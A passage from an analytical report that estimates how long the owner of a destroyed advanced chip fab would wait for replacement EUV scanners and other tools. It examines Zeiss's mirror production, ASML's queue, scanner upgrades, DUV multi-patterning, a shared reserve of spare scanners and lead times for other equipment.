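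None of these laws gives the owner of a destroyed fab in Taiwan or Korea a right to anyone else's scanners. If governments did reorder the queue, they would most likely do it by negotiation, using the laws as leverage and public money to compensate the chipmakers that gave up their places. This could work, because ASML has few EUV customers and most of them depend on the same few governments. But at the 2027 rate, another seven machines would go to their original buyers during each month of talks.

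For the reference fab, my central assumption would be that a quarter of ASML's output goes to replacements, with a half for a well-coordinated response and a tenth for a small owner or a failed negotiation. Assuming the whole output gives a lower limit on the delivery time, but I doubt that would happen. In the larger case, a half is easier to defend because the victims would probably include one or more of ASML's biggest customers, with many machines of their own on order.

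### Fast shipment

ASML can also ship a machine before it has finished testing it, as it did during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022. Normally ASML assembles a scanner, shows in its own factory that it meets specification, takes it apart, ships it, and repeats much of the testing after reassembly in the customer's fab. Under the faster process, which ASML called fast shipment, it skips part of the factory testing and does the final tests and formal acceptance at the customer's site.

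The customer gets its machine some weeks earlier, and the cabin is free sooner for the next one. If the practice took four weeks off a 22-week build time, for example, the same cabins could produce 22% more machines a year, if suppliers delivered enough parts.

Fast shipment would probably save less time for a destroyed fab. ASML's current cuts in build time also come largely from testing, so subtracting the full saving from a build time of 15 or 16 weeks would count some of it twice. Faults that ASML would have found in Veldhoven, close to its spare parts and specialists, would turn up in the customer's fab instead. The final tests also need a working clean room with power, cooling and gas, so shipping a scanner early would save no time if the building were still under repair.

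Fast shipment also distorts delivery estimates. ASML records revenue from a fast-shipped machine only once the customer formally accepts it, so a scanner can leave the factory in one quarter and appear in the sales figures in a later one. A delivery rate estimated from quarterly sales during a period of fast shipments would be too low at first and too high afterwards.

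## Finding what limits a surge in scanner production

The delivery times so far assume ASML keeps to its existing plans. After a disaster, governments might offer to pay whatever it cost to build scanners faster, but the money would probably produce only a handful of extra machines in the first year. A scanner's mirrors take months to make, so nearly every scanner ASML ships in that year will contain optics that were already in production when the disaster happened.

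Those optics come from Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor arm of Zeiss and ASML's only source of lenses, mirrors, collectors and illuminators (the optics that shape the light before it reaches the mask). In its annual report for 2025, ASML says that Zeiss's production capacity limits the number of lithography systems ASML can make. In the notes to its accounts, ASML (2025) adds that Zeiss can make these optical systems only in limited numbers, at its German plants in Oberkochen and Wetzlar.

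The statement about capacity comes from a list of risk factors, where companies warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so it doesn't prove that ASML is short of mirrors today. The production process is better evidence that Zeiss's output can't rise quickly.

### How Zeiss makes an EUV mirror

A mirror starts as a block of glass or glass-ceramic that barely expands when heated, because even a good EUV mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it. *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, 2022) lists the next steps as grinding, polishing, ion-beam figuring and coating, with separate measurements of shape, roughness and reflectivity.

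Grinding gives the block its approximate curve. Robots then polish it, and an ion beam corrects the remaining errors by removing tiny amounts of material. In World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*, Peter Kürz, who ran Zeiss's work on High-NA optics, says that if the mirror were as big as Germany, its surface could deviate from the ideal shape by at most 0.1 mm.

Most of the time needed to make a mirror probably goes into repetition. *Manufacturing high-NA mirrors required a tour de force in metrology* (van Gerven, 2023) describes how Zeiss polishes a mirror, measures it, and polishes it again. Each measurement shows the engineers where to make the next correction, so they have to do the rounds in sequence, and a second polishing machine would not speed up work on the same mirror. Polishing more aggressively is risky because polishing can only remove material. If it leaves one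 spot too low, Zeiss has to lower the rest of the surface to match.

Zeiss measures High-NA mirrors in a vacuum because moving air and sound would disturb the readings. The measuring instrument weighs 150 tonnes and has a chamber about five metres across. No such instrument existed, so Zeiss and ASML developed it alongside the optics. Kürz called it the most complex machine Zeiss had produced, according to Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*.

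The coating consists of about 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. One layer reflects very little EUV light, but the reflections from the whole stack add up to almost 70%, according to *EUV optics* from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. This works only if the layers have the right thickness everywhere on a curved surface. Feigl, of Fraunhofer, put the tolerance for the collector of an early EUV scanner at less than 0.015 nm, a fraction of an atom's width.

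Zeiss could not easily save time by accepting slightly worse mirrors. The light reflects about 11 times before it reaches the wafer, according to the article *ASML* in the newsletter Frontier | Winston (2026). If each reflection returns 70% of the light, about 2% arrives. At 69%, the wafer would receive 15% less light and each exposure would take longer. Errors in the mirrors' shape would be worse, because they would blur the pattern.

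After the mirrors are finished, the optics still have to be assembled and tested. Graeupner (2021), in *High-NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step*, shows these steps for High-NA. Technicians glue each mirror into its mount, test how the module moves, fit the modules into a frame, align them, and check the assembly for leaks.

Zeiss can build the frames while it polishes the mirrors, and Bihr and colleagues show High-NA modules fitted with aluminium dummies in place of mirrors. Zeiss can also work on many mirrors at once. The projection optics of a Low-NA scanner have six mirrors, and if Zeiss starts them together, the set takes as long as its slowest mirror.

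Zeiss's machines and trained staff limit how many mirrors it can work on at once. Suppose a mirror needs ten rounds of polishing, each with a measurement that occupies an instrument for two days (both numbers are invented). One instrument could then measure about 18 mirrors a year, or three sets of six. Making 30 more sets a year would take ten more instruments, plus the polishing machines and staff to go with them.

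### Months per mirror

A High-NA mirror takes around a year to make, according to ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV Lithography*. Kürz said in 2020 that it took more than a year. Both figures come from the manufacturer and are close enough to use.

Published figures for Low-NA mirrors are vaguer. *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* (Van Gerven, 2026) says that production takes months and isn't easy to scale up. Frontier | Winston, a newsletter, also gives "months", but it probably relies on the same public statements. Slackfeed (2021), a blog that reposted an MIT Technology Review article, says Zeiss smooths mirrors with ion beams over "months and months". None of these is good evidence for a particular number.

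Making a Low-NA mirror should take less than the year needed for a High-NA mirror, which is about twice as large and ten times as heavy. Six months seems a reasonable assumption, with a range of four to nine. Assembling and aligning the optics would add perhaps two months, which is also a guess.

Little's law gives a rough estimate of Zeiss's work in progress. If Zeiss supplies mirrors for 65 Low-NA scanners a year and each mirror takes six months to make, it would have about 33 sets in production at any time, or 49 if each mirror takes nine months. Supplying the 110 scanners that ASML is considering for 2028 would take about 70% more sets in production than in 2026, however long each mirror takes.

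### One-time gains and a higher yearly rate

ASML's cut in build time is useful but easy to misread. It gets each scanner out sooner without giving ASML any more mirrors.

Suppose Zeiss supplies optics for 65 scanners a year, and the optics reach ASML as assembly begins. Cutting the build time from 22 weeks to 15.5 reduces the number of scanners in assembly from about 27 to 19. This gives ASML eight extra scanners, but only once, so it ships 73 in the year of the change and 65 in each year after that.

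Now suppose the build time stays at 22 weeks and Zeiss supplies 30% more optics. Once scanners with the extra optics are finished, ASML ships about 85 a year. Over three years at that rate it ships about 250, compared with about 200 if it only shortens the build time.

The last section's estimate that ASML's cabins could turn out 92 scanners a year therefore holds only if Zeiss supplies 92 sets of optics a year. The same reasoning suggests that ASML's plan for 2028 is more demanding than its plan for 2027. If the whole cut in build time took effect in 2027, ASML could ship 85 scanners that year while receiving optics at a rate of only about 76 sets a year. That gain would not recur in 2028, so shipping 110 scanners would require 110 sets, about 45% more. Part of the cut has already happened, so 2027 would be somewhat harder than in this example and 2028 somewhat easier.

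Other emergency measures would also produce one-time gains. ASML has begun sending some systems by sea, and going back to air freight would save the extra transit time once. It could also refit machines from its own research department for sale, as it already does with those it no longer needs. These measures might help a fab waiting for its first few scanners, but they would do little for one that needs 150.

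### Zeiss's expansion

Zeiss is already adding capacity, largely with ASML's money. At the end of 2025, ASML had €1.91 billion in outstanding loans to Zeiss SMT and its affiliates, up from €1.44 billion a year earlier. It had also made €1.19 billion in advance payments to help Zeiss pay for unfinished work, and it recovers these through later deliveries of optics. Since May 2025, new loans for Zeiss's investments have been interest-free, with no repayments for the first three years.

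Zeiss SMT's long-term assets, which include buildings and machinery, grew from €1.9 billion to €3.1 billion in a year, while its sales grew by 23%. Because its assets grew so much faster than its sales, the company may have more room to grow than its current output suggests, though some of the new assets may be unfinished buildings.

Construction takes years. Zeiss broke ground at Oberkochen in May 2022 for an expansion that will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. Staff moved into the first building in July 2026. ZEISS (2026) describes that building as offices, although Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) treats the move as the start of the new capacity. The other buildings will open in stages, and Zeiss is also building a new factory in Wetzlar.

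In August 2026 Zeiss dismissed concerns that it would hold up scanner production. An executive told Bloomberg that the company was well placed to meet rising demand and could expand further if necessary, according to van Gerven. The same article describes two earlier periods when Zeiss did limit EUV output, first when chipmakers began ordering EUV scanners for mass production and again during the pandemic. The executive may well be right about ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028, but that doesn't mean Zeiss could also supply another 30 or 150 sets of optics at short notice.

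Skilled workers may be as hard to add as machines. In 2020 more than 1,000 scientists and technicians worked on making and measuring Zeiss's mirrors. Zeiss SMT says about 2,000 of its 7,500 employees work on High-NA. Moving some of them to Low-NA work might be the quickest way to get skilled help, but it would delay High-NA scanners, and the specialised High-NA equipment might not suit the smaller Low-NA mirrors.

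### Whether a surge would arrive in time

Suppose Zeiss has floor space after the loss and needs six months to get extra polishing and measuring machines working. Making the first extra mirrors takes another six months. Zeiss then needs two months to assemble the optics, and ASML needs four to build the scanner, so the first extra scanner ships 18 months after the loss. If Zeiss already had idle machines and trained staff, the scanner would ship after 12 months. If Zeiss had to put up a building first, the scanner could take four or five years.

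The table shows what such a surge might achieve, with the same loss date and planned ASML output as the earlier delivery table. The surge adds 22 scanners a year from month 18, all of which go to the victims, perhaps because their governments paid for the extra capacity. The 22 is an assumption, equal to a fifth of the output under study for 2028.

| Scanners lost | Victims' share of planned output | Last delivery without a surge | Last delivery with a surge |
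|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A quarter | 16 months | 16 months |
| 30 | A tenth | 35 months | 24 months |
| 150 | Half | 35 months | 30 months |
| 150 | A quarter | 68 months | 46 months |

If it received a quarter of ASML's output, the reference fab would have all its scanners before the surge began, so the surge would not help it. The surge helps most when the victims lose many scanners and get a small share of planned output. In the worst case in the table, it saves almost two years.

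A slower start would reduce these savings. If the first extra scanner took 30 months instead of 18, victims that received half of ASML's output would save less than two months, while those that received a quarter would still save about 17 months. An estimate that relies on emergency production should give the date of the first extra scanner as well as the eventual increase in output.

The surge would also leave Zeiss and ASML with more capacity than they had planned. They might normally hesitate to build it for a temporary need, but customers already want more scanners than ASML can make, so ASML could probably still sell the extra scanners after the victims had recovered.

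### Other parts with a single supplier

Optics are the best-documented limit on scanner output, but a shortage of another part could also limit it. ASML buys many EUV parts from one supplier each, because the volumes are small and the parts are specialised. Its rule is "single sourcing, dual competence", which seems to mean that one company makes a part while another has the skills to do so. The second company would still need time to buy tools, make samples and pass ASML's tests.

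The laser that turns tin droplets into plasma comes from the German firm Trumpf, and ASML developed the light source around it. ASML depends heavily on both Trumpf and Zeiss, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. There is little public information on how long a drive laser takes to build. A cautious estimate would assume that production of lasers and light sources can keep up with ASML's announced plans, but not that it could go much faster.

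New scanners also compete for parts with scanners already in use. ASML's Berlin subsidiary, which makes the holders that grip wafers and masks, reports steadily rising demand for replacement optical components in its audited accounts for 2025 (*Testatsexemplar*). A destroyed fab would stop needing spares, which would free some parts for new machines. The fab's owner would also need replacement immersion DUV scanners, whose lenses come from Zeiss as well.

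Sales at ASML's Berlin subsidiary rose 35% in 2025, according to its accounts, but ASML pays the subsidiary its costs plus a margin, so output may have risen by less. The subsidiary moved some production into rented premises in 2024 to free the site, tore down old buildings there in 2025, and expects to finish their replacements by 2028. Renting could be a quicker way to expand in an emergency, at least for work that doesn't need a building as specialised as a mirror plant.

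### Two supplier fires

A fire in early December 2018 gives some evidence of how much disruption ASML's inventories can absorb. It destroyed part of the production lines and stock at Prodrive, a Dutch company that makes electronics for ASML's scanners. Within days, ASML warned that some deliveries planned for early 2019 would be late. In January it estimated that the fire would push about €300 million of sales out of the first quarter, and it expected to make up most of that in the second. That was about 2.5% of ASML's 2019 sales of €11.8 billion.

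The second fire broke out at the Berlin plant in the first days of January 2022. It burned about 200 of the site's 32,000 square metres but affected an area that made wafer clamps for EUV scanners. Within a week, ASML said it expected no effect on DUV scanner output. Later that month it said it could manage the EUV problem without a significant effect on the year's production. ASML had planned to ship about 55 EUV scanners in 2022 and shipped 54.

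Stocks probably helped a great deal in both cases. When a supplier stops production, the parts on ASML's shelves and in machines already under assembly can keep its factory going while the supplier repairs its lines. Refurbished parts are another reserve, since ASML reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories. At the end of 2025 the Berlin company's stocks were worth about five months of its sales, although that includes raw materials and unfinished parts.

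Both fires involved a small part of ASML's supply chain, and neither affected mirror production. They suggest that ASML can make up for a few weeks or months of lost parts from one supplier. A surge, however, would need more parts than usual from every supplier at once. Stocks might let ASML ship a few scanners early, but it would then have to rebuild those stocks while trying to raise its output.

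## Finding capacity without new scanners

If ASML can't build replacements much faster, the owner of a destroyed fab can look for capacity in scanners that already exist. The world's fabs hold several times as many EUV scanners as ASML ships in a year, so a small increase in capacity across all of them would be large compared with ASML's annual output. But nearly all of those scanners are busy, and most of the owner's options would only move capacity from one place to another.

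### The installed base

Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV scanners. Shipment figures suggest this is low. Data from Maas and colleagues imply that ASML had shipped 181 modern EUV scanners by the end of 2022. TrendForce's *Behind TSMC’s High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper's figure of 40 to 50 systems in a typical year, which would add 80 to 100 over 2023 and 2024. With 48 more in 2025 and about 70 in 2026, the total would reach 380 to 400.

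The number in production use is smaller. Engineers are still installing some of these machines, others are in research centres, and chipmakers may have retired a few of the oldest. The calculations below use a cautious figure of 300. Using 380 would raise the results by about a quarter.

TSMC owned 56% of the installed base of EUV scanners in 2023, up from 50% in 2020, according to press reports that TrendForce cites. Its share has probably slipped since then, because memory makers are buying more. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) quotes an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that TSMC could get 38 of 88 EUV scanners in 2027, or 43%. A share of about half, or 150 to 200 machines, seems reasonable today. Samsung, SK hynix, Intel and Micron own most of the rest. It is probably better to estimate each company's fleet from its wafer starts and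 EUV layers than by dividing up the remainder.

On these figures, the 150 scanners lost in the larger case would be 40% to 50% of the world's total. The table gives rough estimates for the reference fab, assuming its owner had 150 scanners and lost 30.

| Source of capacity | New scanners it could replace | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to the owner's other scanners | 4 to 12 | Weeks for software, longer for hardware |
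| The owner's research scanners | 0 to 3 | Most of a year |
| The owner's other fabs | None during a shortage | – |
| An older line converted to the lost process | None, but it provides a clean room | When new scanners arrive |
| Immersion DUV multi-patterning | None at 3 nm, some output at 7 nm | At once, on lines that already do it |
| Rival EUV scanners | None | After 2030 |

### Upgrading the scanners that survive

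The upcoming NXE:3800F, at 260 wafers an hour, has 13% more throughput than the current NXE:3800E, at 230. A common calculation applies that 13% to 300 scanners and treats the result as equal to 39 extra machines. But the figure compares two new models and doesn't measure the gain from upgrading a scanner that a chipmaker already owns.

Fouquet told analysts in July that ASML offers such upgrades for every version of its Low-NA scanners and plans more for 2027 and 2028, according to Statementdog's transcript. How much each model gains is less clear.

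| Model | Rated wafers per hour | After upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 125 | 155 |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | Gain unclear |
| NXE:3800E | 195 when first shipped | 220, then 230 |
| NXE:3800F | 260 | Due in 2027 |

The full upgrade would speed up an NXE:3800E by 18% if it still runs at its original 195 wafers an hour, but by less than 5% if it already runs at 220. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* reports a significant number of NXE:3800E field upgrades in 2025, so many machines have probably had most of the improvement. Fully upgrading 100 of these machines would add as much capacity as 15 new scanners if they all still run at 195, but only about four if they all run at 220.

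Whether an NXE:3800E can reach 260 is also uncertain. An analyst on the July call suggested that customers might upgrade an E model instead of buying an F, since the two have similar configurations. Fouquet replied that customers want both upgrades and faster new machines, which doesn't settle the question.

If an average gain of 13% really is available, though, the 39 extra machines it represents would be average ones, which are slower than new ones. Assuming the average installed scanner is rated at 180 wafers an hour, 39 of them equal about 31 new NXE:3800Es. Destroyed scanners can't be upgraded, so losing 30 reduces the worldwide gain to the equivalent of 27 new machines. The owner controls only its 120 surviving scanners, and upgrading those would give it the equivalent of 12.

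Even that is an upper limit, because chipmakers are already buying upgrades as fast as they can. That demand helped push ASML's third-quarter service and upgrade revenue about €400 million above its forecast, according to Tom's Hardware. If chipmakers had already made two-thirds of the possible gain before the loss, the owner's remaining upgrades would add the equivalent of four scanners. In the larger case, an owner might have no surviving scanners to upgrade, and upgrading all 150 left in the world would replace about 15 of the 150 lost.

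The main advantage of upgrading existing scanners is speed. According to ASML, many upgrades are mostly software and take little machine time, so some capacity could arrive within weeks. If a large owner gained eight scanners' worth of capacity from upgrades, it would need 22 new scanners from ASML instead of 30. If it received a quarter of ASML's output, the last scanner would arrive after about 12 months instead of 16.

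The extra exposures would be in the owner's other fabs, so they would help restore the company's total output but leave the destroyed fab eight scanners short. They would yield more chips only if the etchers and other tools in those fabs could handle more wafers. Tom's Hardware's figure of 21,600 extra exposures a month for each NXE:3800F, compared with an NXE:3800E, is for a scanner that never stops. At the reference fab's 40% effective use, the gain would be under 9,000.

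### Spare, used and research scanners

It would be prudent to assume that no spare EUV scanner exists until someone identifies one. ASML's published sales figures don't show whether one does. The company sold 12 used lithography systems in the first quarter of 2026 and five in the second, but those totals don't list the types. Tom's Hardware counts eight refurbished machines among the 121 systems sold in the third quarter. Only 17 of the 121 used EUV light, so most or all of the refurbished ones were probably older types. A refurbished DUV scanner would help a fab that has to replace its whole lithography department, but it can't print an EUV layer.

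Spare parts can't make up the lost capacity either. Chipmakers and ASML keep them to repair working machines, and a scanner assembled from stock would still need a complete set of mirrors. The closest thing to a spare scanner is probably a new one delivered before the customer's clean room was ready. The customer would have little use for it until then, but would want it back, or a later one in its place.

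Research scanners are complete machines, and several chipmakers have High-NA models. By September 2026, four customers had ten High-NA scanners in operation and three more were on their way, according to UDN's *ASML High NA EUV 走向量產 已有4家客戶完成裝機* (2026). Some are only for research. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Purchasing Two ASML High-NA EUV Tools for Mass Production* (2025) describes one at Samsung and others being tested at TSMC. Imec, a Belgian research institute, has also ordered a High-NA scanner.

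Intel's experience suggests that High-NA scanners could do production work. ASML reports that Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both High-NA and earlier EUV scanners, with matching yields. But Intel had to qualify each layer separately. High-NA scanners also expose only half the usual field at a time, so the largest chips need two exposures stitched together.

UDN reports that the latest High-NA model ran at 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests. At that speed, all ten machines would do the work of about six NXE:3800Es on layers that need one Low-NA exposure, and about 12 on layers that need two. A single owner would have only a few of the ten, and using them for production would delay the process it was developing.

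### Moving a working scanner

Moving a scanner between fabs involves the same shipping, rebuilding and retesting as delivering a new one, which Patel says takes many months. The owner also has to shut the scanner down and dismantle it in a clean room that is still running. Assuming the move takes six months, the owner of a scanner that makes 67,000 exposures a month loses 400,000 exposures, or about 20,000 wafer starts. At $20,000 a wafer, that is $400 million in sales, twice the price of the machine.

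Moving a busy scanner therefore reduces the world's chip supply unless the new site can make much better use of it. The exception is a scanner that survives in a fab that can't run. If the building is unusable but ten of its 30 scanners can be repaired, the owner could move those ten to another clean room. They would need months of work wherever they were installed.

Another chipmaker has little reason to part with a busy scanner, since each can support about $800 million of wafer sales a year. It might do better to keep the machine and sell wafers to the destroyed fab's customers. Those customers would usually have to redesign their chips for the new manufacturer's process first, but some have prepared for this. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, report that Tesla is developing two of its coming chips for both Samsung and TSMC.

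Used EUV scanners may become easier to find once faster models arrive. A chipmaker short of clean-room space could sell an old scanner and put an NXE:3800F in roughly the same floor area. The buyer would need more of these older scanners for the same output. An NXE:3400C processes 135 wafers an hour at the dose ASML now uses to rate its scanners, so matching one NXE:3800E would take 1.7 of them.

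An old scanner's overlay might also be too inaccurate for the fab. Tom's Hardware lists the permitted error between machines as 1.1 nm for the NXE:3600D and 0.9 nm for the NXE:3800E. A 3 nm line may be able to use either, but a 2 nm line may not. ASML designed the E and F models so that a fab can mix them in one process, which makes an order for new machines easier to fill.

### The owner's other fabs and older lines

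In a normal market, a chipmaker could move some production to fabs that weren't full, but in March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run at over 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of the year. They also expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years, because it first had to build more clean rooms. TSMC was already sending some process steps to other fabs to free up space.

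A chipmaker can choose which customers get its remaining wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate smartphone makers' share of TSMC's 3 nm production in 2026 at 437,000 wafer starts. They estimate that a quarter of these would be enough for 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin AI processors, if memory and packaging were available. A quarter is about 109,000 wafers, or one month's output from the reference fab. Reallocating them would protect the most urgent uses but would not add to total supply.

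An older line converted to the destroyed fab's process would already have a clean room, power, gas and some usable tools. TSMC is converting some of its 28 nm capacity in Taiwan to 3 nm, according to a TD Cowen analyst quoted by Lapedus. A 28 nm line has no EUV scanners, so conversion would save time if replacing the destroyed building took longest, but little if getting scanners did.

A line that already uses EUV could be converted using its own scanners. A 5 nm line that starts 100,000 wafers a month, with 12 EUV layers each, makes 1.2 million exposures a month, enough for 60,000 wafers with 20 layers each. The owner would lose all 100,000 of the 5 nm wafers and would need extra etchers and deposition tools for the more complex process. That might be worthwhile if the newer chips were much more valuable.

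### Printing the layers with immersion DUV

A fab without EUV can use immersion DUV scanners to make chips at 7 nm and even 5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware, but it has to expose and etch the finest layers repeatedly, a technique called multi-patterning. At 7 nm, this takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine for EUV.

Those 25 extra steps reduce yield. If each one ruined 1% of the chips (an invented figure), a yield of 80% would fall to 62%. If each ruined 0.5%, it would fall to 71%. The extra steps also keep each wafer in the fab longer. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made 7 nm chips for Huawei this way, but its cycle times are much longer than they would be with EUV, and it is still unclear whether its yields are good enough for large volumes.

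The method would also need many scanners. If each of the reference fab's 20 EUV layers took 34/9 times as many DUV exposures, the fab would need about 7.6 million DUV exposures a month. ASML's NXT:2100i immersion scanner processes 295 wafers an hour, so at 50% effective use the fab would need 70 machines in addition to those for its other layers. That is about five months of ASML's planned immersion output for 2027. The 34/9 ratio applies to 7 nm, so a 3 nm pattern would need more scanners, if DUV could print it at all.

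DUV multi-patterning is therefore a poor way to re-equip a destroyed 3 nm fab, but 7 nm lines that already use it could make substitutes for some of the lost chips. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel, argued that this could work for AI processors, because much of their recent improvement comes from better design, which engineers could apply to the older process. Dylan Patel agreed that it might happen if demand were desperate enough, but objected that older processes fit less computing on each chip. A large AI model then has to run on more chips, and data moves between chips at least ten times more slowly than within one. Chips for less demanding products would lose less from the switch.

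### Rival machines

A Morningstar analyst quoted by Reuters called fears that rivals are about to catch up with ASML "misinformation". China, which cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, has only a prototype so far. Patel expects China to have working EUV scanners by 2030 but not to make them in quantity. He says ASML took five to seven years to get from working machines to mass production because the early ones were too inaccurate and unreliable. A similar delay would put a useful Chinese supply well into the 2030s, and a fab owner in Taiwan, Korea or the United States might not be able to buy those scanners.

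Canon sells a different kind of machine, which presses a patterned template into the resist like a stamp. It costs $15 million to $20 million and can print lines 14 nm wide. But it processes only 80 to 100 wafers an hour, and its layers can be misaligned by 2.4 to 3.2 nm, more than twice the error of an EUV scanner. Because the template touches the wafer, a single particle can ruin a chip. The machine is most likely to be used for memory chips, where patterns repeat, and no major contract chipmaker has committed to using it for advanced processors.

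### A shared reserve of spare scanners

Governments or chipmakers could instead buy scanners in advance and store them for whoever loses a fab. At $200 million each, 30 Low-NA machines would cost $6 billion. That looks small compared with the possible losses, since Patel estimates that about $1.2 billion of EUV scanners supports the chips for a gigawatt of data centres costing $50 billion.

While scanners are scarce, though, the production lost by keeping them idle matters more than their price. Keeping 30 scanners idle for a year gives up 360 scanner-months of production. Without a reserve, if the reference fab's owner got a quarter of ASML's output, its 30 replacements would arrive over 16 months, after an average wait of about eight. A reserve would therefore save at most 240 scanner-months. If a wafer were worth the same before and after the loss, the reserve could not be worthwhile,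 because breaking even would take one and a half such losses a year. If wafers became three times as valuable after the loss, the reserve would be worthwhile only if the annual chance of losing such a fab were above 50%.

Buying a reserve in a downturn, when fabs have more scanners than they can use, gives up little production. Suppose capital, storage and ageing cost 15% of the purchase price a year, or $900 million. The 240 scanner-months saved would be worth about $16 billion in wafer sales, so the reserve would pay off if the annual chance of loss were above roughly 6%. Counting the harm to the chipmaker's customers would lower that threshold considerably. The threshold would be higher if the building were destroyed too, since replacement scanners might then arrive before anyone could install them.

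Scanners in storage also become outdated. ASML expects its scanners to reach 330 wafers an hour in 2031, and 30 NXE:3800Es would then do the work of only 21 new machines. The older scanners might also be too inaccurate for the newest processes. The reserve could avoid this by selling its oldest scanners to working fabs every year or two and buying new ones, if ASML had machines to sell.

Ownership is probably the hardest part to settle. A chipmaker that bought its own reserve would bear the whole cost of something that also protected its customers and their governments. ASML could hold the machines, but customers waiting for deliveries would object to finished scanners sitting in a warehouse. A group of governments could share the cost, but they would have to agree beforehand where the scanners could go and which company would get them first if two lost fabs at once. Thirty scanners would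 cover only a fifth of the larger case, and a government that had paid for them might insist on having them installed in its own country.

A cheaper arrangement would be to pay chipmakers now for the right to take their places in ASML's queue after a disaster. Every scanner would stay in use until then, but the owner of the destroyed fab would still have to wait for ASML to build the replacements.

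## Estimating the wait for the rest of the equipment

EUV scanners are a small part of a fab's equipment. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* says a typical fab has 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, and Intel's *Press Kit* lists 1,300 tools at Fab 42 in Arizona. The reference fab is large, so it probably has at least that many production tools, and its 30 EUV scanners would be 2% or 3% of them.

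The fab can't restart until it has every type of tool it needs. If the owner got the same priority from every toolmaker, the EUV scanners would still arrive last. But if governments pressed ASML for EUV scanners and left the owner to queue for everything else, the other tools would arrive about two months after the scanners, or more than a year after them in a shortage like that of 2022.

### Why the slowest tool sets the date

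A wafer has to pass through every type of tool in the process, so the type in shortest supply limits the whole fab:

capacity restored = lowest share restored of any type of tool

A fab with all its EUV scanners and etchers but only a fifth of its ion implanters runs at a fifth of capacity. A fab with 95% of its tools back could still make nothing if the missing 5% included every tool of a type it needs.

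One type of tool may delay the first wafers while another delays full capacity. The first good wafers need at least one working tool of each type, so their date depends on the type whose first machine arrives last. Full capacity depends on the type whose last machine arrives last. If EUV scanners arrive steadily over 16 months and deposition tools all arrive between months 12 and 14, the deposition tools delay the first wafers and the scanners delay full capacity.

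### How long chipmakers wait for other tools

Before the pandemic, most tools took three to six months to arrive. By July 2021 the average wait was 14 months, according to TheElec's *Shortage of chip needed for equipment production exasperating situation, sources say*. Evertiq's *Material shortages impede semiconductor equipment lead time* reported in 2022 that the market research firm TrendForce forecast waits of 18 to 30 months for everything except EUV scanners.

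Waits later shortened but are growing again. TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Crunch Reportedly Pushes Lead Times to 24 Months* (2026) cites Asian press reports that the five largest toolmakers now take 1.5 to 2 times as long to deliver as they used to.

| Tool | Main makers | Wait in July 2021 | Wait in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon | 24 months | A year or more |
| Coating and developing tracks | Tokyo Electron, Screen | About 12 months | About 12 months |
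| Deposition and etch | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | 12 to 13 months | 12 months |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials (through Varian), Axcelis | About 10 months | About 12 months |
| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | About 12 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech, Onto | 12 to 14 months | About 12 months |

The 2021 figures come from TheElec, and some may partly reflect tools for older, smaller wafers, which were especially scarce. For 2026, only deposition and etch have their own published figure. I estimated the rest of that column mainly from a general figure in *6個月變1年！半導體擴產遇瓶頸 五大設備廠交期翻倍* (陳, 2026), which reports that tools that once took six months to deliver now take about a year. Using the Korea Times' figure of 18 months to two years would make every wait longer.

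### Immersion scanners and tracks

Immersion DUV scanners are the most likely to take longer than EUV scanners. ASML makes nearly all the advanced ones. Nikon is the only other established maker, and an investor writing in Asia Times calls it irrelevant at the leading edge. ASML can make about 130 immersion scanners in 2026. It plans to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 170, and is looking into another 30% increase in 2028, to about 220. As with EUV scanners, even that won't fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

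The reference fab would need about 40 immersion scanners, assuming that each wafer has 35 immersion exposures and that the scanners, rated at 295 wafers an hour, run at the same 40% effective use as the EUV machines. If the fab's owner got a quarter of ASML's 2027 output, all 40 would arrive in about 11 months, compared with 16 months for the EUV scanners.

The owner might not get a quarter of the immersion output, though. China accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines, so nearly all of those sales were of older types, and they made up about 45% of ASML's sales of those types. A large Taiwanese or Korean chipmaker therefore probably has a smaller share of the immersion queue than of the EUV queue, and so fewer machines of its own to redirect. If the owner got only a sixth of the immersion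 output, those scanners would take 16 months too.

Machines meant for China would be an obvious source of extra ones, but ASML might have to build different models in their place because export rules limit Chinese buyers to less advanced ones.

Each scanner also needs a track, the machine that handles the photoresist steps before and after exposure. Wafers pass directly between the two, so a scanner can't do production work without a track. The reference fab would need at least 70 tracks for its EUV and immersion scanners, and more for its older ones. Tokyo Electron had 91% of the track market in 2025, according to the investment research site Envalith, which makes tracks the closest thing to a monopoly outside EUV. But the company expects its track revenue to grow by more than half in its 2027 financial year. Although some of that growth may come from higher prices, it suggests the company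 can raise output quickly.

### Deposition, etch and their parts

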